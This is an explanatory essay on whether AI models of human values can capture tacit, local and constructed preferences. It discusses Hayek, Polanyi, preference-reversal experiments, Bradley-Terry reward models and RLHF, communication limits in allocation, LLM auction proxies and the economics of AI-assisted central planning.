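# Whether AI models of human values can capture tacit and local knowledge of preferences

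## What people know about their own preferences, and how machines learn it

An AI model of human values is software that estimates what people want, so that an official, a company or another program can act on the estimate. Some are short formulas that rank options for a committee, and others are neural networks that score a chatbot's answers. The models infer what people want from records of what they have said or done, and nobody programs the goal by hand. Researchers call this general task value learning. How good such a model can be depends partly on what people know about their own preferences and on whether the records include that knowledge.

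Suppose a city housing office uses a model of this kind to match applicants with flats. One applicant cleans hospital wards and finishes her shift at midnight. Her file lists her income, household size, the rent she can pay and her preferred district. Based on those data, the best match is a flat eight minutes' walk from the hospital. She knows that the walk follows a canal path where robbers attacked two of her colleagues last winter. The office has no data about the path, and the application form had no question that would have revealed the danger. One more question would fix this failure, but it is much less clear how much of what people know about their own wants a model can take in at all, and how much is lost when an office pools thousands of applicants' answers.

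### Local and tacit knowledge

The canal path is an example of what the economist Friedrich Hayek, arguing against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". He granted that a planner might gather most scientific knowledge by appointing the right experts, but not local knowledge, because nearly everyone has some that others lack. His examples come from trade and include a shipper who earns his living by filling the empty or half-empty journeys of tramp steamers (cargo ships without fixed routes) and an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week. He also included preferences, writing that the economic problem is to use resources well "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

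Hayek gave two reasons why such knowledge does not reach a central office. The office works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter for the decision. Circumstances also keep changing, so a report may be out of date before anyone acts on it. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, using market prices to learn what he needs to know about everyone else. Neither reason implies that local knowledge is hard to express. The shipper could say in one sentence which vessel leaves half empty on Thursday, and a database with a separate entry for the canal path would avoid the lumping.

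Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote about knowledge that people have but cannot express. He developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and gave it its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can keep her balance without being able to say how. Polanyi gives a rule for this in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), but nobody learns to cycle by memorising it. The rule is to correct a tilt by steering towards the side of the tilt, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the tilt.

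His explanation was that people attend *from* many clues *to* the whole they form. Someone who recognises a face attends to the face and is only dimly aware of the features by which she knows it. Turning attention back to the clues can spoil the performance, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and cannot play. If people judge what they want in the same way, pressing them to itemise their reasons may give a worse account of their preferences than watching them choose.

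Polanyi also drew on an experiment by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary, published around 1950. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon reacted as if they expected a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. The experimenters could therefore learn from these reactions what the participants could not tell them. The geology and medical students Polanyi described likewise learned to identify rocks and diseases from specimens, although no teacher could put the distinguishing features into words. Face-recognition software learns from labelled photographs in a roughly similar way. For value learning, this means a machine may be able to learn what a person knows but cannot say.

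He also made the stronger claim that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". A learner driver who has memorised the manual still has to connect its words to pedals and traffic. If he was right, applying even a carefully written list of values depends on skills that are not in the list.

Knowledge can be local, tacit or both. Knowledge of the canal path's danger is local but easy to state. Balancing a bicycle takes tacit knowledge that people all over the world share. A carer's sense of when a particular patient is in pain is both local and tacit.

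In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used the Greek word *metis* for a mixture of tacit and local knowledge, "a wide array of practical skills and acquired intelligence" that people use in responding to changing surroundings (quoted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics). He contrasted it with the general, abstract knowledge that states and their technical agencies use. His later Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), applies the contrast to names. Local names for places and people are very precise for those who already know the area, but officials need names that can guide a stranger and work the same way in many localities.

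Levy (2010), discussing Scott's work, pointed out that Hayek's planner fails to know what he needs, whereas Scott's planners reshape society until it is easier to know, and often succeed well enough for administrative purposes. A housing office does this on a small scale when it divides a city into numbered districts and applicants learn to say that they want "district 4". A model then predicts their stated wishes rather well, because the office has already taught them to form their wishes in terms of districts. Scott did not think that simplification was enough to produce a disaster. According to *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), large-scale social engineering also required an ideology, an authoritarian state willing to act on it, and a civil society too weak to resist. In the housing case, applicants' ability to refuse a flat and explain why gives some protection against a poor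 model.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) extends Hayek's argument to ethics. It argues that ethically relevant knowledge inside software companies is dispersed, like economic knowledge, but that nothing equivalent to the price system gathers it. In Gogoll's example, a developer knows that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer sees this as a technical trade-off and may never recognise it as a question about privacy. A manager may know which users would suffer from it, but does not know about the cache. Colleagues may also discount what a programmer says about ethics. Gogoll therefore holds that participatory design, in which designers work with the people who will use a system or feel its effects, is necessary but insufficient, since participants may not realise that what they know is relevant. His argument is conceptual, with a formal sketch,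 and he does not measure how much knowledge companies lose. It helps explain the appeal of value learning, which tries to build the mechanism for gathering this knowledge that Gogoll finds missing.

### Preferences that form during the choice

Hayek's shipper and Polanyi's cyclist already have the knowledge in question, but the housing applicant may not. She has never had to choose between a short walk home and a spare room for her mother, and she may have no ranking of the two until an officer shows her both flats. Psychologists call a preference constructed when the person forms it while answering or choosing, rather than recalling it. Much of the early evidence comes from gambling experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic at the Oregon Research Institute.

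Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the "$ bet" gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. The bets and sales were all hypothetical.

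If people have a stored value for each bet, they should rank the bets the same way when choosing as when pricing. The students chose the P bet about half the time, but 127 of the 173 (73%) later reversed every one of those choices by putting a higher price on the $ bet they had turned down. They were not indifferent when they chose, since their strength of preference averaged 2.94 on a four-point scale and was as high for choices they later reversed as for those they kept to.

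Carelessness does not explain the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what would happen if each student had one true preference and sometimes answered wrongly. In the best-fitting version of this model, errors in the two directions would be equally common. In the data, 42.5% of responses combined a choice of the P bet with a higher price for the $ bet, and 3.1% showed the opposite pattern. They proposed that people use different procedures for choosing and pricing. A person setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little, so a $16 prize raises the price. A choice has no such starting point. One student said that his valuation of the $ bet changed when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something".

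Paying people did not remove the effect. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel after choosing and pricing each bet three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Six always reversed and five sometimes did. The experimenters repeated the study on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where 44 volunteers, including seven dealers, bought chips with their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972), published in a journal in 1973, reports that players in this replication chose the P bet 229 times among the favourable pairs. In 185 of those cases (81%), the player later priced the $ bet higher. The 81% is a share of choices, so it is not directly comparable with the 73% of students.

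These experiments can be read in at least two ways. People may have settled values that the pricing task distorts. Lichtenstein and Slovic leaned this way in the casino report, where they wrote that rough strategies may do an injustice to a person's "underlying system of values". Or people may have had no ranking of the bets until somebody asked for one, and each way of asking produced a different one. Reversals are consistent with both readings, and interviews with 11 of the students who had played for real money don't settle which is right. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only when the experimenter showed how he could take their points by trading the bets back and forth with them. The other two insisted that both of their answers were what they really felt.

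The pairs were also nearly equal in expected value by design, so a reversal cost little. The experiments are good evidence that the form of a question can determine which of two similarly valued options people prefer. They are much weaker evidence about options that differ greatly in value, and they don't show that the cleaner has no stored preference between a safe walk home and a dangerous one.

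Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this research in *Constructive Alignment* and apply it to AI. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants up to abstract values, and as changing with age, hunger, habit and the act of choosing itself. They write that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation", and conclude that developers should govern how AI systems influence what people come to want instead of treating preferences as fixed targets. The paper synthesizes existing work and makes a proposal, but contains no new experiment. It also reports that choosing changes preferences mostly where they were weak or uncertain to begin with, which limits its own thesis. For a housing model, this suggests that only some of an applicant's answers will hold up under any reasonable wording, and an officer can't tell which ones from a file that stores all the answers in the same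 format.

### How knowledge goes missing, and where

A model can therefore lack knowledge of a preference for four reasons. Nobody may have asked for the knowledge, or it may be out of date, and both of these reasons come from Hayek's argument. People may be unable to put it into words, as Polanyi argued, or it may not have existed until they were asked, as in the gambling experiments.

| | In the housing case | What might supply it |
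|---|---|---|
| **Unasked** | She knows that the canal path is dangerous, and the form has no place for it | Another question, or an open one |
| **Unsayable** | She can tell within minutes of a visit whether a building suits her, but not from what | Her reactions to real flats |
| **Unformed** | She has never weighed a short walk against a room for her mother | A trial, or time with both options in view |
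| **Out of date** | She applied before her mother fell ill | Asking again |

Telling these cases apart is useful mainly because the wrong remedy can appear to work. If an office assumes it has failed to ask about a preference that the applicant has not yet formed, it will add a question and she will answer it. Her answer will look like any other entry in her file, even if a different wording would have produced the opposite answer. More questions of the same type will also not help with knowledge she cannot put into words, but a few accompanied visits might.

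Information can also be lost after the applicant has answered fully and accurately. It passes through four steps. At the **asking** step, somebody decides whom to ask, what to ask and in what form. **Representing** turns the answers into data. For example, the applicant writes two sentences about the canal path in a comments box, and a clerk enters "district 4". **Combining** (or aggregation) merges many people's preferences into one ranking, score or rule. If that is an average that mostly reflects people who walk home at six, the wishes of a few night workers may have little effect on it. At the **acting** step, someone uses the result, perhaps months later, and perhaps without permission to depart from it when the applicant explains the problem in person. Hayek's objection to statistics is about representing, while his case for the man on the spot is about acting, and an office could accept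 one and reject the other.

### How a machine learns preferences

Most methods of value learning start from utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to a person. Few people can report such numbers reliably, so researchers in preference elicitation (any method of finding out what people prefer by asking them or giving them choices) often use pairwise comparisons, which are judgements that one of two options is better. The standard way to get from comparisons to numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score *u* and sets the probability that a person picks A over B at

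P(A over B) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)).

If flat A has a score of 2 and flat B a score of 0, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 88%. Equal scores give 50%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

In practice an analyst runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. If 80 out of 100 applicants pick A over B, the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or 1.39. If 80 out of 100 also pick B over C, the gap between A and C is twice that, and the formula predicts that 94% will pick A over C, although nobody has compared those two. The method therefore needs fewer comparisons, but it assumes that a single scale underlies everybody's answers and that departures from it are noise. An 80–20 split could come from a hundred people who all lean mildly towards A, or from eighty day workers who are quite certain they prefer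 A and twenty night workers who are quite certain they prefer B. The scores are identical in both cases. In the second case, the shift a person works is a hidden context, something that affects people's judgements but is not among the model's inputs.

Applying the formula to the 1971 experiment shows how much the result can depend on how people are asked. The students chose the P bet 51% of the time, which puts it ahead of the $ bet by only 0.04. But they priced the $ bet higher in 88.4% of cases, and a model that learned from the order of those prices would put the $ bet ahead by 2.03. The same 173 people gave both sets of answers on the same day, and the formula fits either set without any sign of a problem. A developer who collects comparisons has in effect decided to count choices rather than prices.

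A housing office could score each of its few hundred flats individually, but a chatbot can produce an unlimited number of answers, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that assigns a score to a piece of text. During training, the network receives pairs of answers along with the one a person preferred, and an algorithm adjusts the network to raise the Bradley-Terry probability of that person's choice. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is 2.13, and the adjustment is larger. After training on many thousands of pairs, the network can score answers that no person has read.

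Reward models are one component of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became the usual way of turning a language model into an assistant. The version in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the language model to imitate them.
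2. The model produces several answers to each request, people rank them, and the developers train a reward model on the rankings.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model of the first step.

The method's main advantage for tacit knowledge is that the people who rank the answers do not have to give reasons. A reader who can tell that a reply is condescending, but not how she can tell, still passes on some of that knowledge when she marks it down. Polanyi's students learned to recognise minerals by the same route. But the reward model can pick up a distinction only if the paired answers differ in that respect and the text contains the relevant clue. Human judgement also enters only in the first two steps, so whatever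 people come to want after the ranking has no effect until the developers collect new data. Finally, the rankings of many people go into one reward model, which under some conditions orders answers as would a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats the others.

Some critics object to using preferences as a stand-in for values at all. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found through citations of four works they regard as canonical, including Ouyang's. Most of the papers never define values and rely on preferences instead, which the critics think risks reducing complex and culturally specific commitments to choices between two options. The critics selected the papers themselves and scored them using their own rubric. They also measured only how researchers write, and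 a reward model might learn a good deal about people's values from comparisons even if its makers never defined the word. More relevant to local knowledge is their finding that many of the papers use other language models in place of human judges. A language model that stands in for the hospital cleaner can take the canal path into account only if somebody has already written about it.

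## Planning an economy with AI

A housing office that decides who gets which flat is planning on a small scale. Since 1920, economists have argued about whether one office could plan a whole economy, including steel and bread production and everyone's working hours. Much of this argument, known as the socialist calculation debate, concerns whether a central body can use knowledge that is spread across many people. AI has revived the debate because a planner today can collect and process far more information than any planning board could in the 1940s.

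### What the planner is supposed to lack

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate by arguing that a socialist state could not use its factories efficiently. If the state owns every machine and every tonne of steel, nobody buys or sells them, and no market prices for them can form. A planner choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one would know how many tonnes of material and hours of labour each needs, but would have no common unit for comparing the two bridges.

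Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. The board would announce a price for each good, let factory managers respond, and then raise the price if there was a shortage or lower it if there was a surplus. By trial and error, it would arrive at prices that Mises thought only private ownership could produce.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes Hayek's 1945 essay as mainly an answer to Lange and his ally Abba Lerner. Hayek objected that the data a planner would need are never "'given' to a single mind". In his view, a scheme that starts from a complete table of what people want and what factories can do assumes the problem away.

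Critics of planning have argued that the calculation is too large for anyone to carry out, that people cannot send the planner what they know, and that some of the knowledge does not exist until people trade. Faster computers do not affect these three claims equally. The claim about trade resembles the psychologists' findings on constructed preferences.

The size of the calculation is now the weakest of these objections. The simplest planning problem asks how much each industry must produce when industries use up one another's products. If *A* is a table of how much of each good goes into one unit of every other good, and *d* is what households want, then total output *x* must satisfy

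x = Ax + d.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports a program that solved equations of this kind for 2,600 linked industries in about eight thousandths of a second. Allocating goods that cannot be split is much harder in the worst case, but twenty years ago solvers could already handle hundreds of items exactly and thousands approximately. However, the program generated artificial values for *A* and *d*, whereas a real planner would have to get these values from people.

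### How much people would have to report

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, make precise the claim that people cannot send a planner what they know. In their model, each person privately knows what every combination of a set of indivisible goods is worth to them. Nisan and Segal ask how much people would have to communicate to find the division that has the highest total value, assuming they answer truthfully, can take turns, and can use any language or code.

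A full description of one person's preferences can require a very large amount of information because the value of a bundle need not equal the sum of its parts. A telephone company may pay far more for radio licences in two neighbouring regions together than for the two separately, and a household may have no use for a second parking space. Every bundle therefore needs its own value. Each of *m* goods is either in a bundle or not, which gives 2^m − 1 bundles, excluding the empty one. Three goods make 7 bundles, and 20 goods make 1,048,575. Someone who gave one value every ten seconds, working nonstop, would need about four months to finish the list for 20 goods.

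Nisan and Segal's main theorem shows that any procedure that finds the best division must also discover prices that support it, which limits how much of this a clever series of questions can avoid. Suppose a flat is worth £900 a month to Anna and £700 to Ben. The office does not need either figure. It can ask both whether they would pay £800, and give Anna the flat when she says yes and Ben says no. But whatever the office asks, the answers must rule out every case in which Ben values the flat more than Anna does. They must therefore establish some amount such that the flat is worth at least that much to Anna and no more than that to Ben. This amount works as a price, as £800 does here, because Anna wants the flat at that price and Ben does not.

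With many goods, the same reasoning produces prices for whole bundles, which may differ from person to person. These prices support a division if nobody would prefer a different bundle at the prices quoted to them, and if no other division would bring in more revenue. Adding up these conditions for everyone shows that no other division has a higher total value. Economists already knew this. Nisan and Segal added the converse, that a conversation which proves a division is best also reveals supporting prices, even if nobody mentions money.

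Nisan and Segal then showed that the list of prices can be as long as a full description of one person's preferences. Their proof uses cases where a small change in one value decides the best division. Suppose there are two goods, a flat and a garage. One household values the flat alone at 6, the garage alone at 1, and both together at 10. A second household values the flat at 9, the garage at 4, and both at 10. All four ways of dividing the goods have a total value of 10. If the first household's value for the garage alone rises from 1 to 1.1, the best division gives it the garage and the second household the flat. If its value for the flat alone rises instead, the opposite division is best. A procedure that didn't ask the first household for both of these values could therefore choose the wrong division. Nisan and Segal showed how to construct such a second household for any set of preferences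 over any number of goods, m, so in the worst case an exact answer requires at least 2^m − 1 numbers.

Settling for an approximate answer helps less than one might expect. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder always secures at least half of the possible value. To guarantee any more than half for 40 goods, the bidders must send about 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal calculate would take 164 years of continuous typing. A network can carry that much data in minutes, so the limit is how much a person can produce. For 20 goods, the minimum is 184,756 bits, or just under two hours of typing, though actual methods may need more.

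The theorem supports Hayek's view that prices are indispensable, even when everybody is honest, but weakens his argument that they are brief. Earlier work had confirmed that one price per good is the most compact message in economies with divisible goods and well-behaved preferences. But when a good's value depends in complicated ways on which other goods come with it, supporting prices take as much information to state as the preferences they summarise. Both a market with one price per good and Lange's board face this problem.

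The amount of communication needed also depends on what the planner knows about preferences in advance. If the goods are substitutes in a strict technical sense, so that none of them makes another more desirable, one price per good is enough, and 20 numbers replace a million. If the goods are identical and people care only how many they get, very little communication is needed for a close approximation. Nisan and Segal conclude that designers of such procedures should specify which kinds of preferences they work for. Dishonest answers are a smaller obstacle than they may seem, since suitable payments can reward honesty while multiplying the communication by at most the number of people plus one.

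Their theorem does not cover tacit or unformed preferences. It assumes that each person already knows the value of all 1,048,575 bundles and could state any of them on request, so the burden comes entirely from collecting those values. Real people would probably be harder to plan for, since they would also have to work out many of their answers on the spot.

### Language models that bid for people

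Someone who knew a bidder well could answer many of these questions for her. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, built software that tries to do so in combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles. Every bidder has a proxy, a program that questions her and deals with the auctioneer on her behalf. The auction runs in rounds:

1. Each proxy sends the auctioneer a list of bundles and what they are worth to its bidder. If a bundle is not on the list, its value is that of the most valuable listed bundle inside it.
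2. The auctioneer computes a division of the goods, with prices, that would satisfy everybody if the lists were complete.
3. Proxies whose bidders would prefer something else at those prices gather more information and extend their lists, and the auction repeats.

The older type of proxy starts with an empty list. When its bidder prefers a different bundle, the program asks what that bundle is worth, then removes items one at a time to see which ones matter. It eventually learns her values exactly, but only after many questions. Huang and colleagues replaced it with several designs based on a language model. In the simplest, the model chose the next question. Another also estimated the value of every bundle the bidder had not mentioned and cut each estimate by a quarter to avoid overbidding. They then had the estimating proxy begin with one open question in ordinary language.

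| Proxy | Interactions with each bidder to reach 75% of the possible value |
|---|---|
| Older method | 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | About 10 |
| Language model also guesses unstated values | 4 |
| As above, with one open question first | 2 |

Nearly all the improvement came from guessing, and choosing questions more cleverly made almost no difference. The open question then halved the number of interactions again. This is consistent with Nisan and Segal, who allowed that prior knowledge of people's preferences could reduce communication. A language model's training text contains a great deal of such knowledge, for example that people who buy a tablet often want the matching pencil and rarely want a second tablet. Guessing should therefore reduce communication most for people with common tastes, and it is more likely to be wrong for someone like the hospital cleaner.

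A bidder can correct a wrong guess if the auction continues for long enough. Huang and colleagues also tested a hybrid that began with the language model, switched to the older method after ten rounds, and gradually gave the model's guesses less weight. It kept the early gains and still ended with the best division, although the older method learned a bidder's exact values about ten interactions sooner. Each auction had only six goods, which make 63 possible bundles. Twenty goods would make more than a million, so a hybrid cannot be relied on to reach the best division in an auction of that size.

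The larger limitation is that no people took part. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, played all 27 bidders as well as their proxies. It first wrote a description of each bidder's tastes, then revised it to add dollar values for particular bundles and rules for judging the rest. When the proxy asked its open question, the bidder therefore had a coherent text that contained the answer. The test could not include preferences that a person has not yet formed or cannot put into words. The researchers did check that a Google model derived similar values from the same descriptions, but this only shows that the texts were clear. Newer models might guess better than gpt-4o-mini did, but the test would still not show how proxies cope with a person who cannot say what she wants. Huang and colleagues propose experiments with human bidders as the next step.

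In concurrent work with a similar gap, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025, *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*) used language models to help simulated users report which combinations they would like, in settings such as university course allocation. They note that the designers of an existing course-allocation system carefully tested whether it made students better off before a university adopted it, and say their own method would need the same testing.

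### Who should decide once knowledge can move

Hayek thought the person on the spot should make the decision because she knows things that others don't. She may lose that advantage if software can extract what she knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this with a café chain that has two local managers and a headquarters, and ask who should own the cafés. Ownership matters in the model because no contract can specify the effort a manager puts into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, so she will make that effort only if she expects to gain from it.

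The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds when it joins the others, taken over every possible order of joining. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of these, the manager comes before headquarters and adds only what she could produce alone, because the managers cannot team up without headquarters. In one order she joins headquarters by itself, and in two she joins last. Her reward for a little more effort is therefore half of what that effort adds when she works alone, a sixth of what it adds when she works only with headquarters, and a third of what it adds when all three cooperate.

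The third that comes from full cooperation is the same whoever owns the cafés, so the comparison depends on the rest. Let *v* be what her extra effort adds when she works with headquarters and only her own café is in use. The effort adds a fraction α of *v* if she owns that café and works alone, and λ times *v* if headquarters can coordinate both cafés.

| | Manager's reward if headquarters owns the cafés | Manager's reward if managers own them | Better owner |
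|---|---|---|---|
| **Local knowledge stays with the manager** | v/6 | v/6 + αv/2 | The managers |
| **Local knowledge can move to headquarters** | λv/6 | v/6 + αv/2 | Headquarters, if λ > 1 + 3α |

Suppose *v* is £12 and α is a quarter. A manager who owns her café gets £3.50 for the extra effort. If headquarters owns it but her knowledge stays in her head, she gets £2. Coordination does not help here, because a café is useless without the knowledge that goes with it. When headquarters bargains with one manager alone, it owns the other café but cannot run it. Headquarters has the same incentives under either arrangement, so the managers' incentives make local ownership better, as Hayek concluded.

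If AI can copy the manager's knowledge into a database, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, which restores the gains from coordination. If coordination doubles the value of her effort, she gets £4 under central ownership, which is more than £3.50. If it raises the value by only half, she gets £3. She breaks even when coordination multiplies the value of her effort by 1 + 3α, which is 1.75 here. Headquarters may still be the better owner somewhat below that point, because owning the cafés also raises the return on its own investments. AI therefore removes the obstacle that had made local ownership best in every case, but it does not make central ownership always best.

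Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add a limit on how much headquarters can process. If it can handle only *K* of *N* cafés at a time, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and the same α, coordination must multiply the value of effort by more than 2.61 if headquarters can handle five cafés, and by more than 1.31 if it can handle all ten. They expect AI to raise *K* by reading longer documents, searching large archives and working faster. They say AI also makes knowledge transferable by digitising old records, learning skills from recordings of people at work, and finding patterns that no person had noticed. They suggest that Walmart's head office may now know more from sales data about a customer's fondness for peppermint ice cream than a local shopkeeper does.

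Sales data show what customers chose from the shelves, though, and don't record when a customer wanted something the shop never stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that preferences are a kind of knowledge which machines "may always struggle to learn perfectly", especially when tastes are unusual, but they expect AI to reduce this difficulty over time. They also recognise that people may want a human to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a defendant. Better prediction does not satisfy that wish, because the wish is about who decides.

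Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model also treats local knowledge as something that can be handed over once and for all. It includes the manager's effort, but covers only a single round of learning and production. Neighbourhood tastes change, so somebody has to keep learning them. If a manager gains less from doing so after headquarters has taken over, the database may gradually fall out of date. Elsewhere in the chapter, they mention that central control may weaken people's incentive to build skills, and that local decisions can have an advantage in turbulent periods.

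Their evidence that centralization has begun comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields told each shop through a central computer system when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987 and let central managers decide what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the equivalent measure has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that spend heavily on information technology have tended to grow larger.

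The two company histories are direct evidence that headquarters took over decisions. The market share figures are weaker evidence, since a large firm can leave many decisions to its branches, and firms also grow by buying competitors. These changes mostly happened before modern AI, with technology that transmitted sales counts and schedules. They show what companies do when explicit information becomes easier to transmit, but much less about tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the evidence consistent with their predictions and leave the question of whether adopting AI makes firms more centralized for later research to test.

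In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the chapter, Goldfarb questions the assumption that tacit knowledge sits mainly at the edges of a firm. He argues that a franchise's headquarters has much tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions follow a written manual. If AI makes headquarters' expertise transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI performed as well as teams without it, and online platforms such as Shopify that give small sellers tools once reserved for large companies. He also doubts that a model of the firm supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

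Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the logic can work this way, but think central ownership will remain attractive where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. Neither side has measured which kind of knowledge AI moves more easily. General skills such as forecasting seem easier to send out from the centre than knowledge of local tastes is to send in, because a forecasting method works in many towns and stays useful for years, while a record of what one street wants for lunch may be wrong by next summer. Goldfarb's scenario depends on small firms being able to get good AI at a reasonable price, which he thinks is likely if several developers compete.

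### A planner in a simulated economy

*AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, places AI alongside markets and bureaucracies, whereas many discussions of planning treat it as a possible replacement for them. The essay describes language models as a new way of organising relations between people, because a model connects its user with the many people who wrote its training text. On this view, a planner who consults a language model draws on a summary of other people's knowledge, much as a buyer does when she looks at a price. Prices respond within days when people stop buying, but they don't record why people stopped. Text can include reasons, but a model's training data stay the same until its developers add to them.

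A simulation published in June 2026 illustrates how difficult it is to compare such institutions fairly. Fernández Salguero's program generates artificial economies with 150 industries and 140 firms, and lets a planner and two kinds of market run each one. A separate part of the program then scores the results on eleven measures, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights, with lower scores being better. Over the first ten economies, the planner averaged 0.10, an ordinary market 0.31, and a market with extra hedging and smoother prices 0.27. The planner also won in five further economies and under every weighting of the measures that the program sampled, and a search for conditions that would make it lose found none.

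Fernández Salguero then examined why the planner always won, and concluded that the simulation does not show planning to be superior. The program gave the planner, at no cost:

- the complete table of which industries need which inputs
- every industry's production capacity and labour requirements
- the required quality of each good, and a list of the essential ones
- a summary of "hidden" local information, averaged by region and slightly blurred

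The planner had to estimate only demand, and its estimates were off by about 3% on average. The simulated firms did not use the table of inputs, which helped them because they could produce goods without buying any materials. But the program also assigned firms to industries at random and did not allow new ones to enter. In the economy that Fernández Salguero inspected, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm. The planner supplied every industry and followed a rule that raised the supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand wherever capacity allowed, which the scoring rewarded. The planner's score for violating rights was fixed at zero before the simulation began.

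Another hundred simulated economies produced the same winner, unsurprisingly, since they all had the same asymmetries built in. The most relevant asymmetry here is the regional summary, because the program had gathered in one place the local knowledge Hayek described before the planner made its first decision. Demand also existed as a number from the start, with some random drift in the markets, so no simulated household had to discover what it wanted. Fernández Salguero recommends giving each household and firm only the information it could plausibly observe, and making the planner rely on reports, audits and delayed statistics. Until somebody runs that version, the simulation supports little more than the claim that solving the equations is easy once the data are in the computer.

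### From planned economies to humanity's preferences

Some proposals for aligning AI would have a powerful system serve humanity as a whole by combining everyone's preferences into one objective and pursuing it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection to this idea that is made to central planning. They would rather have many AI systems, each aligned with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. The people concerned would negotiate those standards.

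The argument about communication does carry over, at least in form. Segal (2007) extended the result on prices from dividing goods to a large class of social choice rules. He showed that the least informative way to verify that an option satisfies such a rule is to give each person a "budget set" of alternatives and confirm that she likes none of them better than the option. Any procedure that follows the rule has to find these sets. So a planner who does without money and markets still has to learn a good deal about what each person would accept instead.

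How much people must report depends on how many decisions the system takes together. If residents choose between three tram routes, each can describe her preferences with two numbers, which show how much she prefers her favourite to each of the others. An AI system that settles 20 yes-or-no questions at once faces 1,048,576 combinations. If each answer affects how people feel about the others, the system needs about a million values from each person, as the auctioneer did. If the questions are independent, 20 numbers per person are enough. This gives some support to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' preference for many systems with limited roles, although separate systems lose the gains from coordination that are central to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. An AI system could also guess most of the values, as the auction proxies did, if people accept results that are good on average but not guaranteed.

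The claim that some knowledge does not exist until people act seems to carry over most strongly to AI models of human values. People have no settled preferences about many things that a very capable system might do, because nobody has yet faced those choices. Anyone who fixed an objective in advance would have to guess the missing preferences. This is an argument against computing preferences once and then acting on them for years. It is a much weaker objection to a system that asks people again as each choice approaches, just as Lange's board would have revised its prices.

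The analogy fails when it comes to alternatives to planning. Hayek could point to a working price system, but there is no market price for how a chatbot should answer a question about suicide. Fernández Salguero also notes that prices do not automatically account for rights, fair distribution or public goods. Prices give more weight to people with more money, too, which most proposals for combining humanity's preferences try to avoid. Somebody still has to ask people about these matters and combine their answers, even in the negotiations Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend.

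Negotiated standards can still require less knowledge than a full set of preferences would. Tenants and officials could agree that a housing system must explain its suggestion and let the applicant refuse it without losing her place in the queue. The cleaner could then turn down the flat even if no one at the meeting had heard of the canal path.

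## Training a chatbot on pooled comparisons

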